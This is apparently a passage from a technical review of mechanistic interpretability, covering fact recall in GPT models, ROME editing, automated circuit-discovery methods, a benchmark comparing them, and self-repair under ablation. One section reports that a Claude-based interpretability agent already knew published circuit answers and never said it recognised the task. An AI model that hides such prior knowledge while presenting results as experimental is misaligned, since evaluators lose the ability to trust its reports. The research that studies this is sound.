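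The results also depend on the tokenizer. A model that reads one digit at a time could work through a sum column by column and might learn different rules. Even in a single model, the circuit can vary with the form of the question. Rai and colleagues found separate addition circuits for several versions of the task in Llama-3.1-8B and tested five pairs of them on each other's prompts. Both circuits worked in three of the pairs, and only one did in the other two.

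### Tracing a fact

For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, predicts "Seattle". It must have stored this fact in its parameters during training. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place with causal tracing, a form of denoising that takes three runs:

1. Run the prompt normally and store the model's internal states.
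2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one stored state at one layer and token position, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers use the name to add what the model has stored about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt. Noise is a crude way to corrupt a prompt, as the name task showed, but later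 work on GPT models also found that MLPs at the subject's last token are important.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how a model picks out one fact among the many it has stored about a subject. The researchers studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". They describe three steps.

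**The model adds information about the subject.** Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the subject's last token into a list of the 50 highest-scoring words. In the later layers, nearly half of these words occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Zeroing the outputs of early MLPs at this token reduced the share of related words by about 88 per cent, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

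**The relation reaches the end of the prompt.** The researchers stopped the last token from attending to the words that express the relation, here "is owned by", in a few adjacent layers at a time. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 per cent. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60 per cent, and this effect appeared in later layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does.

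**Attention heads extract the answer.** On 68.2 per cent of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, the output of at least one attention layer at the last token had the right answer as its top word. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads were not just copying the most prominent word. In 30.2 per cent of these cases, the weights of some head map the subject directly to the answer. Attention heads therefore seem to store some of the knowledge themselves, contrary to the simple picture in which MLPs store facts and heads only move them. However, converting intermediate vectors to words is only approximate, especially in early layers.

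*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) gives further reason to doubt that there is one route to the answer. It describes several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to the right answer, although each may be insufficient alone. Suppose the prompt asks for the country of the Colosseum. One component adds 2 to the logits of words connected with the Colosseum, including "Rome" and "Italy", and another adds 2 to the logits of countries, including "Italy" and "France". "Italy" then gets 4 and the others get 2, even though neither component favors it over the other words it boosts. As with the partial rules for sums, examining only one of these components would not reveal the answer.

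The roles of attention and MLPs in factual recall may also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important for recall in GPT-type models, but finds that models based on Qwen, a newer family, rely more on attention than on MLPs. The account built on GPT-2 and GPT-J may therefore not hold for newer models.

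### Locating a fact and editing it

If the model stores a fact in a particular MLP, it should be possible to change the fact there. Meng and colleagues developed a method for this, called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the MLP's second matrix W as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key k is the pattern of neuron activations at the end of the subject's name, and the value is the vector that the MLP then writes into the stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for a value v that makes the model predict "Paris", and replaces W with

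W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the subject now retrieves the new value. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys are common and keeps the change to other memories small. On one standard test, the edited models gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

Meng and colleagues took this as support for their account of where facts are stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested fact by fact whether causal tracing shows where to edit. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each one at several layers, and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new answer. If tracing shows where to edit, edits at layer 6 should work best for the facts with the largest tracing effect there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success at layer 6 was −0.13,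 and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this by 0.1 percentage points.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variance. It helped most when the edit had to restore a fact on a prompt whose subject had noise added, which is the situation that causal tracing creates.

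Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, and that an edit to another layer can override what those layers contribute. This is plausible because ROME searches for whatever value produces the new answer, so a successful edit does not show that the edited layer supplied the old one. Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing measures where the model carries information on a normal run, while editing depends on where a change is most effective, and that researchers should not use one to validate the other. They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Their experiments cover short factual prompts and models of up to six billion parameters.

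Geva and colleagues cite this discrepancy as their reason for studying how models recall facts rather than only where they store them. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) questions whether the edits change knowledge at all. It tests ROME edits by stating the edited fact in reverse and by replacing a word with a synonym. Edits that worked well on the original wording did much worse on both tests. ROME seems to change an association between particular words, so even a successful edit is weak evidence that researchers have found where the model stores the fact.

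### Inside the lookup

Researchers have found it much easier to identify the MLPs that matter for a task than to explain what happens inside them. The clearest example is *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind project that set out to do both. The team chose a narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays, to study how a language model stores facts in superposition.

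The search for components succeeded in narrowing the lookup down to five MLP layers. These layers take the summed vectors of the tokens in an athlete's name and produce a vector from which a linear map can extract the athlete's sport. When run separately from the rest of the model, they gave the right sport for 86 per cent of the athletes in a filtered set. Few studies have isolated such a small part of a trained language model that still does something useful.

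The MLPs' nonlinear step is essential here because a linear map can only give each name a score and add up the scores. Suppose a positive total means basketball and a negative total means baseball, and that John Smith and Paul Jones play basketball while John Jones and Paul Smith play baseball. The scores for John and Smith must then add up to more than zero, and so must those for Paul and Jones, so the four scores together are positive. But John plus Jones and Paul plus Smith must both be negative, which makes the same four scores add up to less than zero, so no set of scores can work. The model has to respond to combinations of names, and it can do so only in the nonlinear step, which researchers can't simplify by multiplying matrices.

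Nanda and colleagues ruled out some simple hypotheses about how the neurons do this, but mostly failed to find one that worked. This may be partly because one athlete's sport is almost no help in predicting another's, whereas knowing how the model subtracts 68 from 226 helps to predict how it subtracts 67, since both calculations follow the same rules. If the model has memorised each athlete's sport separately and spread that information over many shared neurons, there may be no description of the neurons much shorter than the list of athletes and their sports.

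Two years later, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, still called the mechanisms of fact storage unclear. They constructed MLPs that store a chosen set of facts instead of analyzing trained ones. This can show how an MLP could store facts efficiently, but researchers would still have to check whether trained models store them the same way.

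## Automatic search for the components

Wang and colleagues found the name circuit by hand, through many rounds of path patching. This doesn't scale, because testing an edge takes a new run of the model on every prompt. Testing each of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small on 200 pairs of prompts takes about 6.5 million runs. CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, has 3.9 million edges, and each run takes about a hundred times as much compute, so the same test would need roughly ten thousand times as much compute in total.

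*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides the search for a circuit into three steps. Researchers choose a task with its prompts and score, decide how finely to divide the model, and then patch repeatedly until only the important parts are left. Several algorithms now automate the third step. Most take a model, a score, and pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and return a list of edges.

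### Removing edges one at a time

The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the full graph and choose a threshold τ.
2. Take the component closest to the output that the search has not visited yet.
3. For each edge into this component, replace what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Measure how much this raises the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the remaining circuit.
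4. If the divergence rises by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search reaches the input.

ACDC kept 68 of the edges in GPT-2 small on the task of comparing years. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and the resulting circuit included all five component types from the published explanation.

ACDC tests each edge on what is left of the circuit, so the result can depend on the order of the tests. In the either-or toy model, where head A or head B is enough to produce the answer, removing A first does no damage, so ACDC drops it. Removing B would then destroy the answer, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC tests B first, it returns a circuit with only A. Conmy and colleagues found that order affected the result in one of their experiments, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated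 runs on the same task return different edges.

ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. It never recovered the negative name movers when it used the logit difference as its score, and it recovered them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds. Its results also depend on the replacement values. On two Tracr models, whose circuits researchers know in advance, ACDC did poorly with values from corrupted prompts but found the exact circuit at any threshold with zero ablation.

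### Scoring every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effect of patching each edge without patching any of them. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts. The gradient ∇ᵥL describes how fast the task score L changes on the clean prompt when the input to v moves slightly in each direction. If corruption lowers one number in that input by 2, and L rises by 0.5 for every unit of that number, the estimated effect is −1.

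One run on each prompt gives all the outputs, and a single backward pass (the procedure that computes gradients in training) gives the gradient at every component's input. EAP computes the edge scores from these by multiplication, ranks the edges by absolute score, and keeps the top k. Researchers also apply the approximation to whole components and call this attribution patching.

EAP's estimates are rough. Syed and colleagues compared them with the effects of real patching in a small model that completes Python documentation and found an R² of only 0.27. EAP typically overestimated the effects. Even so, it recovered the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks.

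Recovering published circuits turned out to be a weak test. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, ran EAP on six tasks in GPT-2 small and measured how faithful its circuits were. On subject-verb agreement, the circuits had no faithfulness until they reached 1,000 edges. EAP had selected many heads without selecting any edge that led into them. Such heads receive only corrupted input, so the researchers discarded them, which left the 100- and 200-edge circuits empty. EAP had scored one essential edge, from the embedding to the first MLP, too low.

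### Averaging the gradient

A gradient describes only small changes, but patching can make a large one. Suppose a component's output a is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference is 4 × min(a, 1), which rises until a reaches 1 and then stays flat. Patching in the corrupted output lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0, so the real effect is −4. But the gradient at a = 2 is zero, so EAP gives a score of (0 − 2) × 0 = 0.

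EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced, takes the gradient at several points between the two prompts. It blends the prompts' embeddings in different proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients. With m blends, the score is

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(blend k)

where blend k contains a share k/m of the clean prompt. If a grows in proportion to this share, five blends give the following gradients:

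| Share of clean prompt | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Gradient | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 1.6, so the score is −2 × 1.6 = −3.2. This is much closer than zero to the real effect of −4, and more blends would bring it closer. In practice, five blends were enough, and they took up to five times as much compute as EAP.

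Averaging also makes KL divergence usable as the score. EAP cannot rank edges with this score because the unpatched model's divergence from itself on the clean prompt is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient is zero for every edge.

On all six tasks, the circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP. EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with the effects of real patching, though their total error was not consistently smaller than that of EAP's scores. Hanna and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better ranking of the few most important edges. On the name task, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8.

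### Replacing the gradient

Relevance patching, or RelP (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a factor from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining neural networks. It still multiplies this factor by the activation difference. The propagation starts with the score at the output, such as a logit difference of 4, and divides it among the components that produced it. It then divides each component's share among that component's inputs, and so on back through the layers, with rules designed to keep the total at 4.

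In the backward pass, these rules treat some of the model's nonlinear steps as constants. A neuron in GPT-2, for example, multiplies its input x by a number Φ(x) that rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. Suppose x is −0.75 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, so the neuron's output rises from −0.17 to 0.84, a change of 1.01. The gradient at −0.75 is almost zero, so a gradient method predicts almost no change. RelP holds Φ at its clean value of 0.23 and predicts a change of 0.23 × 1.75 = 0.40. That is still too low, but the neuron no longer seems irrelevant.

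Like attribution patching, RelP needs two forward runs and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on 100 name prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with real patching, and RelP had a correlation of 0.956. RelP's gains were smaller for attention outputs.

One of RelP's rules treats attention weights as constants, so relevance cannot flow back through a head's queries or keys. RelP should therefore underrate components that matter because they change where a later head attends, such as the S-inhibition heads in the name circuit. Li and Subramani found that RelP and EAP-IG often select different components for the same task.

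### Learning which edges to keep

Methods that score edges separately can miss effects that appear only when several edges change together. Edge Pruning, from Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead treats the whole search as a training problem. The model's weights stay fixed, and each edge from component j to component i gets a mask zⱼᵢ between 0 and 1. Component i then receives

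input to i = Σⱼ [ zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) y′ⱼ ]

where yⱼ is the output of j in the current run and y′ⱼ is its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge, a mask of 0 replaces it, and values in between mix the two. Training adjusts all the masks together to reduce the KL divergence from the full model, plus a penalty that pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. At the end, the algorithm rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

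Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on the name task in GPT-2 small, with circuits that kept about 3.4 per cent of the edges. All the runs used one H100, a high-end graphics processor.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
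| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

If the model were certain of the right name, a circuit that chose between the two names at random would have a divergence of 0.69. ACDC and EAP both had higher, and therefore worse, divergences at this size. Edge Pruning hardly slowed down with more prompts because the number of training steps stayed the same.

The main drawback of Edge Pruning is its memory use. Each component can have a different set of incoming edges, so the model can't keep one shared residual stream and has to store every earlier output separately. Running it on CodeLlama-13B took 32 H100s. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "(not False) and False". With instructions in the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 edges had an accuracy of 79.25 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the full model. With solved examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 edges reached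 87.25 per cent, compared with 89.25 per cent. Both circuits contain less than 0.04 per cent of the model's edges, but Bhaskar and colleagues examined only a small region of them. They warn that a faithful circuit can still misrepresent the model. This applies especially to learned masks, since training rewards any set of edges that reproduces the outputs.

Two later methods try to make learned masks faster or easier to apply. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) introduces HAP, which first uses EAP with a generous cut-off to discard the least promising edges, then runs Edge Pruning on the rest. HAP took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone, and reached almost the same KL divergence. It also kept all four S-inhibition heads, some of which EAP alone dropped from small circuits. Gu and colleagues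 tested HAP only on the name task in GPT-2 small.

*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) finds circuits without corrupted prompts. The method mixes each component's output with random noise of the same mean and variance, and trains the mixing weights to preserve the model's predictions while letting through as little information as possible. The components with the least noise form the circuit. Researchers don't have to design a corrupted prompt for each task, but they lose the control that paired prompts give them over which property varies.

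### Comparing the methods on a benchmark

Most of these papers use their own tasks, circuit sizes and scores, so their results are hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. For circuits, it covers four models with up to eight billion parameters and four tasks: choosing the right name, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions.

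Each method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the edges. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR (circuit performance ratio) rewards circuits that do the task well, while CMD (circuit-model distance) penalises any departure from the model. If faithfulness rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows to 10 per cent of the edges, then stays at 1, CPR is 0.95 and CMD is 0.05. If faithfulness were 1.25 at every size, CPR would rise to 1.25, but CMD would worsen to 0.25. CMD is therefore better for judging how well a circuit explains the model.

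The table gives CMD (lower is better) for some of the methods and tasks. Dashes mark combinations that took too much compute to run. The learned mask is a method by Li and Janson, who also proposed optimal ablation.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Sums, Llama-3.1 8B | Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Easy science, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
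| Real patching, edge by edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | – |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG did best on average. Circuits made of whole components did badly, partly because the benchmark counts all of a component's outgoing edges, so these circuits are never very small. Real patching did much worse than its approximations on Qwen-2.5, which is more surprising. Mueller and colleagues could run it on only a few examples, which may be part of the reason. They also note that it tests each edge separately, so it may predict poorly what happens when many edges change at once.

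The benchmark also includes a model trained to use a known circuit for the name task. The researchers measured the probability that each method ranks an edge in that circuit above one outside it. The probability was 0.71 for EAP-IG, 0.73 for EAP and 0.81 for a slower variant of EAP-IG that blends the components' outputs instead of the prompts. Real patching scored 0.28, worse than random. The methods are therefore much better at finding edges that reproduce a model's behaviour than at identifying the edges it actually uses.

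*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on the same benchmark. Three teams entered the part on finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of several methods, including EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, and raised CPR for names in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43. At 2.43, the circuits average more than twice the logit difference of the full model, so the gain comes largely from leaving out components that work against the answer. Another team recalculated the EAP-IG scores on different samples of prompts and discarded edges whose scores changed sign. This method's CMD was as low as 0.01 for names in Qwen-2.5, but 0.45 for colours in Llama-3.1, where ordinary EAP-IG had 0.14. Neither set of results includes RelP.

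Both scores give little weight to small circuits, which are the ones researchers most want. Circuits with up to 1 per cent of the edges cover a hundredth of the range, so a method that failed completely at these sizes would lose only about 0.01. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in the table could therefore correspond to large differences between small circuits.

### Choosing the size

Averaging over circuit sizes lets researchers compare methods without choosing a threshold, but explaining a task still requires one particular circuit. With every method, the researcher has to control the circuit's size, through τ in ACDC, the number of edges k in EAP, EAP-IG and RelP, the target sparsity in Edge Pruning, and the maximum number of components or edges in IBCircuit.

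The threshold τ in ACDC limits how much each removal can raise the KL divergence, but not the total increase. With τ = 0.01, ACDC could remove a hundred edges that each raise the divergence by 0.009, and the finished circuit would have a divergence of 0.9. A lower threshold reduces this problem but keeps more edges that barely matter.

Hanna and colleagues fixed the faithfulness instead, looking for circuits that recovered at least 85 per cent of the model's performance with 1 or 2 per cent of its edges. But the number of edges needed can vary widely between tasks. To predict that "diamonds, and other" continues with "gems", EAP-IG needed 2,000 edges for a fully faithful circuit, and EAP's circuit of that size was only half as faithful. If faithfulness rises gradually with size, no particular number of edges marks the boundary of the circuit, and the percentage of edges a task is said to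 use depends on the chosen cut-off as much as on the model.

### Saying what each component does

All these algorithms output a list of edges or components without describing their roles. Conmy and colleagues left the interpretation to researchers, who still have to inspect attention patterns, design new prompts and test their guesses. For a circuit with more than a thousand edges, this can take far longer than the search.

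In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried to automate working out what each component does, using an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. They gave the agent the components of six published circuits, including the name circuit and the circuit for comparing years. For each component, the agent proposed several hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and revised them based on the results. It could use activation patching, attention patterns and the logit lens, and write its own prompts. It made an average of 14 tool calls per component. Claude then sorted the components into groups with similar roles, and GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched the published ones.

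The agent matched many of the published descriptions, but did no better than the same model given a fixed set of results and asked for an answer in one step. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the original research. One study had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the preceding token only 42 per cent of the time.

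The more serious problem was that Claude already knew some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked what it knew about the name circuit, without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads by layer and number and described their roles. It also wrongly included 2.2, a previous-token head, among the duplicate-token heads. During the experiments, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and it mostly avoided the original terminology, so the problem would have been easy to miss. For other circuits, it could often guess plausible roles from the task alone.

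To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy changed little until shuffled results made up about 70 per cent of the mixture, then fell sharply. The agent must have used the evidence to some extent, since the noise would have made no difference if it had simply recited the published circuit. Below 70 per cent, it might have relied on memory or still been able to detect the pattern despite the noise.

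Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their QK matrices or their OV matrices should hardly change the model's predictions. They used the size of the change as a distance between heads and scored each grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are closer to their own group than to others. On five circuits, the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. This test avoids the problem of memorised answers, but it checks only the grouping, so an agent could pass it and still describe every group wrongly.

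## When a behaviour is spread over many components

The working hypothesis is that a small share of a model's components accounts for most of its performance on a task. The hypothesis can fail in at least three ways. When a researcher removes an important component, spare components may compensate for the loss. The answer may come from many small contributions, none of which matters much alone. And the most important components may be general-purpose ones that every task needs, so finding them reveals little about the specific task.

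The table shows what an ablation experiment would find in three toy models, each with a logit difference of 4.0.

| How the model produces the answer | Loss from removing one component | Loss from removing all of them | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A adds 4.0, and head B adds 3.0 only if A is missing | 1.0 (head A) | 4.0 | Unaffected |
| A hundred components add 0.04 each | 0.04 | 4.0 | Unaffected |
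| One MLP prepares every token for all later components | 4.0 | 4.0 | Fail too |

Ablation understates the contribution of head A and misses head B, because removing B alone changes nothing. A search that tests the hundred small components one at a time may discard them all. The MLP gets the highest possible score, but it would get the same score on any other task.

### Self-repair

Backup name movers in GPT-2 small were an early example of spare components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the total effect of patching in its output from a different prompt. For most prompts and layers,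 the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since this ablation also disrupts later layers that rely on the missing output.

The later layers had changed their outputs. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, these two changes together made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

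Ablating a whole attention layer is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead, and used ordinary text rather than one kind of prompt. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to this logit. Its output on unrelated text would add roughly nothing, so swapping that in gives ΔDE = −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The ablation credits the head with 0.2, which is 40 per cent of what it adds on an ordinary run.

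Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the later layers of models of several sizes and families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head. Researchers therefore can't correct an ablation score by multiplying it by a fixed factor.

### What makes up the loss

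Some of the repair involves no other head or MLP. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the vector's length. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the vector. The model then divides by a smaller number S′, which enlarges everything that remains:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

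If a logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The rescaling therefore offsets 0.19 of the 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they consider the figure rough. Zero ablation can make the problem worse. For one head in Pythia-160M, it sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's own contribution to that logit was positive.

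Erasure is a second mechanism. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds to its output by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often do much of the erasing. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases they examined. But the neurons differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron appeared on more than 16 per cent of the tokens among the ten neurons that compensated most. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in ways that largely cancelled out.

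Attention heads can erase too. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes the main role of head 10.7, one of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. If earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text, this head lowers that token's logit, which keeps the model from copying too confidently. When a researcher ablates the heads that copy the token, head 10.7 has nothing left to suppress. This mechanism explains 76.9 per cent of the head's impact on the model and, in one narrow task, 39 per cent of self-repair.

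Erasure and backup can give the same ablation result for opposite reasons. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a component that writes x and a later one that adds f to it, for an output of x + f. In pure erasure, f is always −x, so the output is always zero. In pure backup, f is zero until the first component fails and then supplies the missing value, so the output is always correct. Ablating the first component changes nothing in either case. With erasure, this result is accurate because the component makes no net difference on an ordinary run, and its direct effect overstates its importance. With backup, the component does produce the answer on an ordinary run, and the ablation shows only that the model can replace it. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to check what the later component does before the ablation.

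Erasure seems to be common in newer models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers write into the residual stream on ordinary text, without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the model tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The cosine similarity between adjacent layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Changing the strength of a layer's output also changed how strongly the next layer opposed it, so the opposition was at least partly a response to that output. GPT-2 did not show the pattern, so experiments on GPT-2 small may understate how much adjacent layers cancel each other in newer models.

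### Why models have spare components

Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout explains why models can cope with losing a component. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because the model they studied was trained without dropout. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would favour models that can cope with the loss.

Rushing and Nanda consider a different possibility, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer and each layer reduces its remaining error. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the earliest one that does it leaves less for the others. If a researcher removes that head, a later one does the job instead. In the name task, the backup name movers began to copy names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally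 read, which fits the hypothesis. They also found a head in GPT-2 medium that contributed less when they added its own output to its input, as if the job were already done. However, induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to have backups, so the hypothesis can't cover every component. Some repair may also be a side effect of putting the model in a state that never occurs naturally, as the rescaling example suggests.

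Partial self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits, because a search only has to decide whether each component belongs in the circuit, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Halving the score of a very important head seldom excludes it, although it can exclude a borderline one. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation fixed, or using path patching. None of these would reveal a backup component that is inactive on ordinary runs. Finding one requires ablating several components together.

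### Measuring consistency and specificity

Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant. General-purpose components cause the opposite problem, because they look important for whatever task a researcher happens to study. Li and Subramani tested for this on six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions
- choosing the right name
- answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects
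- answering easy school science questions
- answering harder school science questions

They used five models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B.

They first found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, made up of the 10 per cent of units with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit S then consists of the units that appear in at least half of these individual circuits. If Cᵢ is the circuit for example i, consistency is

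reuse = average over i of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

With 20 units in an example's circuit, 18 of them also in S, reuse for that example is 90 per cent.

To check that the circuit matters, they removed it from the model by zero ablation and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Removing any large set of components does some damage, so they also removed a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of units and the same mix of heads and MLPs:

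necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If the model scores 100 per cent intact, 80 per cent with the random set removed and 20 per cent with the circuit removed, necessity is 0.6.

Measuring a circuit's specificity requires comparing it with the circuits for other tasks. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy on a task from removing its own circuit, minus the average drop on the same task from removing each of the other five circuits. If removing the task's own circuit lowers accuracy by 70 points and removing each of the others lowers it by 65 on average, the gap is 5 points.

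Li and Subramani ran the whole procedure on heads and MLPs, then again on individual MLP neurons, and with two attribution methods.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
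| Mean specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

Component circuits are consistent but hardly specific, while neuron circuits are fairly specific but not consistent. This holds for both attribution methods and both kinds of ablation.

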